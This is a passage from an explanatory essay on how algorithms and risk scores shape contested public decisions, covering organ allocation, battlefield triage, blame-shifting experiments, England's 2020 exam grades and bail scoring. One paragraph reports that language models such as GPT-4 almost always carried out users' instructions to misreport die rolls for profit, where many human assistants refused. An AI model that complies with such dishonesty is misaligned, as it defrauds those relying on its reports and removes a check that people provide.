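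The network used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare considerations two at a time. Suppose a participant says that urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant, and that survival matters three times as much as saving travel time. The weights are then in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, or 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Alcorn told a conference on the method that hundreds of people took part.

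Staff could also estimate the weights implicit in the existing rules from which patients those rules had placed first, much as an outsider can infer a ratio of harms from a bail threshold. In October 2020 the lung committee compared the weights implicit in current policy, its own members' weights and the wider community's, which differed, according to OPTN (2020). The committee decided to focus on the differences. The following week, members discussed their preferences before repeating the exercise, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2020).

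This method exposes disagreement much better than it resolves it. If half the participants want urgency to count for 60 per cent and half want 20, the average is 40, which nobody chose. The volunteers may not resemble the public either. But the committee saw the competing numbers and had to choose among them under its own name, which a hospital that buys a finished score never has to do. Early modelling suggested that the new rules would reduce deaths on the waiting list by more than a third.

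### Britain's liver score

Britain also consulted the public before automating liver allocation, but with a worse result. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the national system that replaced regional ones in 2018. The system was meant to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. For every adult on the list, software uses 28 facts about the donor and patient to estimate how long the patient would live with and without the liver on offer. The difference is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

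One would expect this to favour the young, who have more years to gain. In practice it favours the old, because the software counts only the first five years. If a patient would live W years with a transplant and N years without one, the gain within a horizon of H years is

gain = min(W, H) − min(N, H)

In a hypothetical case, patient A would live 4 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while patient B would live 1 year without and 12 with.

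| Horizon | A's gain | B's gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 4 | B |
| 10 years | 6 | 9 | B |
| 15 years | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| Lifetime | 26 | 11 | A |

Doubling the horizon to ten years would not help A at all. She would need one longer than 15 years. (The real score uses probabilities instead of fixed dates of death, but the cap works in the same way.)

Among patients assessed in Edinburgh, the score gave those aged 60 or over a median benefit of 1,317 days, compared with 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost identical for the two groups, at a little under the five-year maximum, so nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without one. The cap matters because most recipients outlive it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* puts five-year survival after a planned adult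 transplant at 83 per cent.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recount how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, uncovered the problem. She learned of the score by accident. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually tried different ages on a web calculator that a surgeon had built. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority "no matter how ill" they were. Doctors could not override the score, and there was no appeal.

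A patient group had given this warning through official channels in 2015, three years before the launch. The designers kept the five-year limit because they had good data for five years but not for longer. The choice seems to have been one of convenience, and nothing suggests that anyone made it to avoid an argument about age, but it still settled a contested value question. There is a case for putting B first, since A has four years in which another liver might become available and B has only one, but nobody made that case in public. The scheme's stated aim was to gain years of life, and a simulation broken down by age could have shown its designers that they were passing over the people who stood to gain the most.

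Narayanan and colleagues see a wider temptation to avoid argument. They write that no committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for having drunk heavily, and that a calculation which seems to come from the data lets its members agree without endless debate. They would accept a system that simply maximises benefit if a democratic process had chosen it. They also concede that participation is "no panacea", given how long the American kidney reform took.

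NHS Blood and Transplant has since corrected parts of the score. In the score's early years, cancer patients rarely received liver offers, because the software predicted that they would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer. The service updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was already in hospital, but neither change lengthened the five-year horizon.

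A reader of the essay replied that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list and that the system it replaced was also a statistical formula. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system saves more lives and don't call for its abolition, although it fits their definition of predictive optimization. Thousands of patients are waiting, donated livers must be used quickly, and medical outcomes are easier to predict than crime, so the presumption against prediction can probably be overcome in organ allocation. But someone should have had a duty to answer the patient group's letter.

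### Triage that copies a trusted medic

Military researchers have tried a different approach, in which software copies a particular person's values and nobody has to agree on a rule. When DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called In the Moment, it observed that difficult battlefield decisions often have no single right answer and that experienced commanders disagree. Its manager, Turek (2024), explains in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that researchers plan to identify the attributes that guide trusted people's decisions, build triage software to match them, and score how close the match is. He defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision.

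Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with military medics in October 2025. Researchers first used simulated emergencies to measure whether each medic would treat an injured attacker before his victim, how much she cared about the length and quality of the life she might save, and whether she would favour someone from a military background like her own over another person with comparable injuries. The medics then reviewed decisions by a simulated lead medic whose priorities either matched theirs or did not, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no figures for how many would.

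The figures, whatever they are, will be hard to apply to machines, because the researchers told the medics only afterwards that AI was making the decisions. The trial tested whether people trust a colleague who shares their priorities, and they may feel differently about software.

The design also gives the casualties no say in which values the software applies. A medic who hands decisions to software built on her own values resembles the department chair who picked committee members sure to vote her way, except that the medic hides nothing. Two soldiers with the same wounds could get different treatment depending on whose priorities the software was built to follow. In the First Geneva Convention of 1949, governments agreed that only urgent medical reasons may determine the order of treatment. That appears to rule out one of the attributes, coming from a familiar regiment, even as a tiebreaker.

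Medics already differ in these ways, but usually nobody measures the differences. A programme that can describe each medic's priorities could help an army debate which priorities its triage rules should permit, and the same software could then apply the decision to everyone. The programme has since turned to another subject. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) promised a second phase on mass-casualty triage, but by January 2026 Kitware, one of the contractors, was describing a second phase on cybersecurity in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). In that phase, the software has to balance keeping data secret against keeping systems running.

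## Does pointing to a machine reduce blame?

People who hold these four views disagree about facts and law as well as values. They dispute whether officials who point to a machine get less blame, whether an official who is given a score still makes the decision herself, whether courts accept the machine as an excuse, whether anyone can identify the value choice inside the system, and who in a company is responsible for that choice. Researchers have tested the first question by staging or describing a bad decision and measuring how harshly people treat whoever was in charge.

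### Studies that found less blame

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran an experiment with real money. They gave 149 people at a German university ten logic puzzles each. Participants then chose whether to submit their own answers or those of a stand-in, which was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The algorithm was programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer picked one answer at random, and if it was right, a third person received a bonus. That person could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away, and set the amounts for each possible case before learning what had happened.

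People on average gave a small reward even for a wrong answer. In the algorithm group, they gave €0.85 to someone who had relied on her own wrong answer and €1.30 to someone who had let the algorithm answer. In the other group, delegating to a person made hardly any difference (€0.73 against €0.83). When the answer was right, delegating made no significant difference in either group.

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to evade punishment, but their evidence is weak. They tested each group separately, and a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Judging from their published figures, a gap this large between the groups would occur by chance about one time in five. The experiment also used logic puzzles, which have correct answers, so nobody was delegating a choice between values. And participants didn't exploit the advantage.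 About 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly at the puzzles.

A survey experiment in China comes closer to the situation of an official facing the public. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, asked 1,098 citizens about mistakes by government authorities. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made the mistake, or had helped an official make it, than when a person had acted alone. They blamed the authorities more when they were told how deserving the victims were.

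*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of sexism in hiring that measured anger instead of blame. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first round of screening gave women lower ratings. Some read that a personnel specialist did the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. People thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and statistically this accounted for the whole difference. Five replications, including one with about 1,500 people in Britain, gave similar results.

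An official worries more about anger at the institution, and the results on that are mixed. Bigman and colleagues found that people were angrier at a company from the start if it screened applicants with an algorithm rather than a specialist (24 against 11). After people learned of the discrimination, the difference was not significant (65 against 60). In another study, people rated two discriminating companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60). People also gave less praise to companies that hired unusually many women if an algorithm had done the screening.

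The machine had a larger effect on views about legal liability. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men about a lawsuit for intentional discrimination. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 when an algorithm had rated the women and 67 when a person had. But such a lawsuit requires proof of intent, so the men may simply have been applying the law as the researchers described it.

The benefit depends on people seeing no prejudiced person behind the machine. When Bigman and colleagues told participants in a further study that the programmers worked for a firm known for treating women badly, the machine provoked as much outrage as a human decision-maker. The basic finding may not be reliable either. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite result for the same discriminatory act, based on four studies with 1,252 people.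 In any case, a county that sets a harsh bail threshold may have no prejudice to hide, and its critics may object only to how it ranks liberty and safety.

### Studies that found no relief

Ozer and colleagues tested whether an algorithm shields an official from blame. They wrote a story in which a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Some of their 2,765 American respondents read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Everyone then rated how much the judge was to blame.

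Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the full scale. The increase was about 6 per cent for a judge who rejected its advice to imprison the driver. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from software. Respondents' willingness to vote for the judge did not change.

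Ozer and colleagues then repeated the main comparisons with 1,423 new respondents. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and no longer statistically significant. The safest reading of the two studies is that the algorithm made little difference to blame.

In the second study, respondents who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgment, and those who said so assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues call this a perception of abdication and offer it as an explanation for the blame. One respondent wrote of judges, "they hold the office". The researchers acknowledge that the statistical method behind this explanation is open to challenge, but the explanation fits the complaint that delegating is itself a decision for which someone is responsible.

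When the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 per cent more blame than those with the least. A judge who expects to face voters with high trust in experts therefore has some reason to follow the algorithm. Judges may also believe that following it protects them, whatever the public thinks. A study of Kentucky bail decisions that Ozer and colleagues cite proposes this belief as a reason why judges follow lenient recommendations.

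In the experiment's story, a judge was too lenient and a pedestrian died as a result. The experiment doesn't show how people would assign blame when a judge jails someone needlessly, a mistake that seldom reaches the news.

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. Dutch respondents may have been unusually alert to the issue after their country's scandal over automated fraud accusations.

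But respondents held the organisation less responsible if an outside supplier had developed the algorithm than if the organisation had developed it itself. This is a problem for accountability because public bodies buy much of their software. A county that keeps a vendor's default threshold has still chosen that threshold, yet it might get less blame than a county whose own analysts set one.

Making a system easier to understand may not correct this. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people's blame for an AI system, its developers and its users did not depend on whether the system could explain its decisions. They blamed designers and users more when they thought a decision was unfair or harmful. Making a system seem human, however, appears to affect blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* describes an experiment on incidents such as racist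 photo labels, in which the researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who saw a more human-like mind in the AI tended to blame it more and, when they had to divide the blame, to assign less to the company.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them isolates a cause.

| Study | Who might be blamed | What the machine did | Measure | Effect of the machine |
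|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | A fellow participant in Germany | Gave the answer that counted | Money | Milder punishment |
| Tao and colleagues | Government authorities in China | Decided, or helped an official decide | Survey answers | Less blame |
| Bigman and colleagues | A company, mostly with American respondents | Screened job applicants | Survey answers | Less outrage at the act, mixed results for the company |
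| Ozer and colleagues | A judge in the United States | Advised | Survey answers | None, or slightly more blame |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Public organisations in the Netherlands | Produced a discriminatory result | Survey answers | None |

One explanation is that people expect more of someone who holds public office. A judge has a duty to judge, while a participant who lets an algorithm solve a puzzle has no similar duty. This explanation fits the American and Dutch results, but in the Chinese study public authorities did get less blame.

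The machine's role might matter instead. The judge received only advice and could reject it, so respondents could reasonably hold the judge fully responsible. In the German laboratory, the algorithm's answer replaced the participant's own. But the Chinese respondents assigned less blame even when AI had only assisted, which does not fit this explanation.

The form of punishment is a weaker explanation for the differing results. People may be more careful about taking money from a stranger than about marking a number on a scale, because taking money has a real effect on the stranger. That could explain why the laboratory result differs from the American one, but the Chinese and American results also differ, and both of those studies used surveys.

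That leaves the country as a plausible explanation for the Chinese result. People who trust their government's technology more, or expect less chance to question officials, might respond differently to the same excuse. But the types of mistake also differed, which could explain the result too. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same story to people in several countries and varying only whether the machine advised or decided.

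All five studies also concern outcomes that nearly everyone regrets, such as a wrong answer, a death or discrimination. None covers a contested value question, such as where to set a bail threshold. A family angry about the threshold might accept that the software worked perfectly. Pointing to the machine might deflect blame better in such cases, because no obvious error prompts people to look for a culprit. It could also work worse, if people recognise that the threshold is a policy choice.

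### Handing over a decision to spare oneself

An official may hand a hard choice to an AI to avoid feeling responsible for it, even if the public blames her no less. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) tested for this motive in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, using a dictator game in which participants divided $10 with a recipient who had to accept the result. Participants could involve ChatGPT, although this made the session much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less than the others did.

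ChatGPT only carried out the transfer, by giving the recipient a payment code, so people used it more as a messenger than as a judge. Other participants had an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, so the researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of automation.

Tontrup and Sprigman found that participants with generous inclinations were more likely than selfish ones to choose to involve ChatGPT, which is evidence against the explanation that those who involved it were more selfish to begin with. They think generous people feel worse about keeping money and so gain more from sharing the responsibility. People who considered the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it.

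Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 participants a choice between two donations, neither of which would benefit the participants. A $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation would buy vitamin A for seven children. Both can save lives. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it and never learn the result. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an AI that the researchers did not describe further.

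In the first experiment, with 800 people in Germany, 17 per cent delegated the moral choice when they could give it to an AI, and 7 per cent when they could give it to a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28 and 18 per cent. People were more willing to leave the choice to a machine than to a stranger, though in every version most of them made it themselves. This contrasts with surveys in which people say they don't want machines to make moral decisions. Those surveys usually ask people to judge somebody else's use of a machine, while participants in these experiments faced the unpleasant choice themselves.

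Hüholt and Szech then varied the stakes. For some participants the choice was hypothetical, and for others there was a one-in-ten chance that the researchers would make the donation. Real stakes raised delegation to the AI from 26 to 30 per cent and lowered delegation to a person from 21 to 16 per cent. Real stakes also raised participants' rating of AI's ability to make such decisions from 2.63 to 2.81 on a five-point scale among those who could delegate to the AI, but the rating stayed at 2.47 among those who could delegate only to a person.

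Hüholt and Szech take this as evidence that people persuade themselves to trust the AI because they don't want to make the decision. The effect is small, and it could arise without any self-persuasion, since participants who learn that researchers will let an AI direct real donations might infer that the AI is a good one.

The reasons people gave in the first experiment are compatible with either reading. The reported percentages work out to about 13 people who said they delegated to the AI to hand over responsibility, and about 12 who said they delegated to a person for that reason. Most of the AI's extra popularity came from the roughly 30 people who said it would make a better decision, which only one person said of a human delegate. These people knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who decided for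 themselves, so it imitated the kind of stranger most people had chosen not to trust with the decision.

Delegation can also make it easier to ask for something one would not do openly. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

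- When participants had to state which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports.
- When they chose a set of examples to train it on, about 50 per cent chose the honest set.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

The last figure may overstate how dishonest people were, because turning the dial one notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. The pattern still fits Köbis and colleagues' explanation that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. An agency that writes detailed rules for refusing hardship payments has to look at each refusal it is ordering, but it can avoid this by telling a model to balance fairness against savings.

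The result was different when participants wrote instructions in ordinary prose. About a quarter asked for cheating, and they did so about as often with a language model as with a human assistant. About half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully when told to, but the models, which included GPT-4 and others since superseded, overwhelmingly complied. Staff may object to an official's instructions, and that check disappears if the official delegates to software that always complies.

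In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine making personnel decisions. Participants were somewhat more inclined to leave dismissals to an algorithm than promotions, but this depended on whether they had tried the algorithm and how far they trusted it. Overall, their dislike of algorithms outweighed any wish to avoid blame. People also sometimes delegate to a machine when others can't tell, even though they can't then use it to deflect blame. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed about 41 per cent of their decisions to a language model when the people they were dealing with could not tell, and those people ended up no worse off.

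### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of Covid-19. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, instructed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades by another method and keep their distribution similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual consulted the public on how to do this and received more than 12,000 responses.

Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have earned, and ranked their pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's statistical formula used only the ranking. It started from the grades the school's previous pupils had achieved in the subject, adjusted them if the new pupils had better or worse results in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. If a school entered 20 pupils for chemistry and the formula produced two As for it, the third-ranked pupil got a B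 at best, however good her work was.

Any method of awarding grades for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, would have disadvantaged someone. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of entries with an A or A* from about 25 to 38 per cent, which would have been unfair to pupils in other years and made it harder for universities to choose. The formula held the share to about 28 per cent but disadvantaged strong pupils in schools with weak records. People who accepted these figures could still disagree about whether consistency between years mattered more than fairness to each pupil. Williamson had put consistency first in his instruction.

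The formula also unintentionally favoured private schools. The statistics were unreliable for very small classes, which are more common at private schools, so Ofqual used the teachers' more generous grades for those classes. The share of top A-level grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

When the A-level results came out on 13 August, 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Pupils demonstrated outside the education department, chanting obscenities about the algorithm. Four days later, Williamson and Ofqual let pupils have the teachers' grades where these were higher. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

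The formula had kept the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, as the government had asked, so it had not mutated. Since Williamson had stated that aim in public, there is little reason to think that ministers chose a formula to avoid an argument. Johnson's remark was an attempt to avoid blame after the fact.

Blaming the algorithm did not save the policy, but the first people to lose their jobs were officials. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned the day before Johnson's speech. On the day of the speech, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, would leave because Johnson wanted new leadership there. Some pupils had lost university places before the reversal. In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator had advised holding exams with pupils spaced apart,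 and that Williamson had decided on calculated grades without consulting it further.

Williamson stayed in office until September 2021, but the excuse may not be why. Scotland's education secretary, John Swinney, also kept his job after abandoning a similar scheme and apologising for it two days before England published its results.

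## Do judges with risk scores still decide?

Defenders of risk scores usually say a score only informs the judge, who makes the final decision. If so, a court that buys a score hasn't delegated the question of how to weigh a detention against a rearrest. But a score might change what judges decide even though they formally remain in charge. Judges might also ignore the score, and then the public would learn little from a county's published threshold about who goes to jail.

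### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Turning a prediction, such as a 30 per cent chance that a defendant will be rearrested, into a recommendation to release him requires a threshold, and choosing that threshold requires a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Courts often introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one judges respond to. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky because the state introduced them separately.

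From March 2011, Kentucky officials scored defendants with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. A total of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of each arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to be released. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not post $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

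In June 2011 a new state law kept the scores and added a recommendation of "lenient bail", meaning no money, for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered about 90 per cent of cases, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32 per cent. Legislators set the cutoff below 14 points, when matching the judges' existing practice would have required a cutoff below 4. They had weighed liberty against risk very differently from the judges, and the scores did not determine that choice. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

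Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. This comparison cancels out any change that affected all defendants equally. The rate of lenient bail rose about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31 per cent, a relative increase of about half.

Her second method looked only at defendants near the line. Those with 13 points differ little from those with 14, but under the new law only those with 13 got a recommendation. Lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. Some of that gap had other causes, because the label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at the line and defendants above it were more likely to have a felony record. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier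 gap leaves 6.2 percentage points. Since 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40 per cent.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been responding to a prediction they had previously ignored. To estimate how many, Albright examined the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Adjusting for the other 20 per cent or so reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. She concludes that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

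### Cover against blame, or something else?

Albright explains the result with a model of a judge who cares about her reputation. In simplified notation, the judge demands money when

p × B > q × J

Here p is the chance that a defendant released without paying will be rearrested or miss court, and B is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. q is the chance that requiring payment will keep the defendant in jail, and J is the downside for the judge of jailing him. B is large because the public can see when a release goes wrong, while needless detentions rarely come to light.

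The recommendation told judges nothing new about a defendant's risk if they already knew the risk level. But it could reduce the blame a judge would face for leniency, because she could now say that she had followed the legislature's advice. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Her best evidence against the idea that judges were simply better informed comes from people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a label to see that such a person is low risk, yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

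This makes new information about defendants an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that judges were thinking about blame, which Albright didn't measure. Judges may have complied because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy. On a hurried phone call, agreeing may have been easier than giving even a two-word reason. Or they may have concluded from the law that their old standard was too harsh. Any of these would produce the same figures. Comparing judges about to face voters with judges who had just been re-elected would help test whether blame mattered, since fear of it should affect the first group more.

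There are other reasons for caution. The roughly 150-page law changed policing as well as bail. Albright excluded the offences for which the law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, but she had less than three months of data from before the change. The effect may also have faded. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites an earlier evaluation in which Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as official support waned, fell just as sharply.

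If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges may have overestimated their protection from public blame, since the American experiments found that following an algorithm gave a judge none. They were at least pointing to a legislature that voters could remove. A judge who follows a vendor's default threshold might feel just as protected, though no elected body chose that threshold.

### Judges who override the score

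Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The scores therefore had some influence, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and the paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

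Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less culpable. The scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. The increase was 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have mistaken this kind of mercy for poor prediction. Judges with risk scores were still deciding for themselves the contested question of whether youth should reduce punishment.

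The judges' discretion also had drawbacks. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that if judges had strictly followed the scores, incarceration would have fallen, although young people would have received longer sentences. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same score.

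Virginia also introduced a risk score for sex offenders that allowed longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences for sex offenders fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac offer one possible explanation, which is that a low score gave judges a "political shield" for leniency, much as Albright proposes for Kentucky.

The most direct test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person but showed it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first year's cases:

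| | Cases | Released without a cash payment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw the assessment | 948 | 705 (74.4%) |
| Judge did not see it | 943 | 705 (74.8%) |

These numbers are compatible with a real effect of up to about four percentage points in either direction. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average. The share of women released without paying was 84 per cent with the assessment and 79 per cent without it, while the share of men was 72 per cent with it and 74 per cent without, though chance could explain both differences.

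Dane County's assessment included a recommendation, so recommendations don't always change decisions. One possible reason is that the judge already released three-quarters of defendants without cash, whereas Kentucky's legislators were asking judges to be far more lenient than before. The assessment's recommendations also didn't lean strongly towards release. Imai and colleagues thought they might be too severe unless a new crime is much worse than an unnecessary detention.

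Other evidence points to small effects. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that judges frequently ignore the tools, which have therefore done little to reduce money bail and detention. Dyevre's review of the research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 per cent of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendation. This is consistent with the other findings, because a judge can agree with a recommendation that didn't influence her decision.

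### Using the score when it helps

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts to find out when they use risk scores. Many doubted the scores' accuracy but still turned to them when they had little time. One judge said that if he had not prepared, he would open the file and go straight to the score.

The same judges set aside scores they disagreed with. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old who had a tenth of a gram of crack and a high score based on a long record. She refused to impose the maximum conditions that officials recommended. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not take into account. She had handled the previous six cases within half an hour.

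Some judges also valued the score as protection. Judge Hall admitted citing it to justify a release that a victim opposed. Judges opened most of the hearings Esthappan observed by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they wanted to depart from a score, they routinely said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

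Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. His interviews are better evidence that judges are selective than that they are punitive, since Judge Hall used the score to defend leniency. The interviews also record only what judges say they do, which may differ from their effect on defendants. Still, a judge who can cite or dismiss the score keeps the power to decide and gains an excuse. A family told that the assessment guided the decision can't tell whether the judge would have decided the same way without it.

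### When seeing a score changes the weighing

A score may also influence a judge who thinks she is using it only as information. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) separates a decision into two steps. A person first estimates the risk, then weighs it against other things, such as the defendant's liberty. Supporters of risk scores assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the person weighs it.

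To test this, Green and Chen asked 2,140 members of the American public to make simulated decisions about bail and government loans for home improvements. They wanted to know whether people who perceived the same risk would decide differently after seeing a score. If two people think a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of rearrest, and the one who saw a score is more likely to detain him, the score has affected how she decides, not just her estimate of the risk.

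The scores made people's predictions more accurate, but they also changed how people weighed the harms against each other, though nobody had proposed that change. In the bail decisions, participants reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan decisions, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid.

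The effect on bail was small, and the participants were not judges. Experienced judges might resist it, as those in Virginia resisted jailing the young. But Green and Chen point out that judges share many of the public's biases. If a score does shift judges this way, asking them whether they still decide for themselves won't reveal it, because they will sincerely answer yes.

### Does human oversight check the tool?

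Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required, since they are poor at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt. It also leaves the overseer to take the blame, as in Elish's crumple zones. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it, and then to submit that case for democratic review.

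Defenders can reply that judges do more than approve the software's output. Judge Garcia knew about the magazine, which the score did not include. Virginia's judges protected young offenders from a tool that counted youth only as a risk factor. Full automation would remove both safeguards and leave defendants with no one to persuade at the hearing.

This is a good argument for keeping judges, and Green was not calling for their removal, but it doesn't show that judges check the tool. A judge can notice that a score looks wrong for the person in front of her, but she can't learn from a five-minute hearing that the tool overstates risk throughout the county, because that takes records of what happened to hundreds of defendants. She is also unlikely to find out who set the cut-off for "high risk" or why. Her overrides could help if the court recorded them with reasons and published the totals,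 because a pattern of overrides would show where judges and designers disagree about values. Without such a record, the public may wrongly assume that someone has checked the tool because a judge is present.

### What Wisconsin's judges may do with a score

The leading American case on the subject concerned whether a judge had really decided for himself. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His COMPAS risk scores were high on all three scales. When the judge ruled out probation, he cited the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process, partly because the way it was calculated was secret.

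In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a risk score when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

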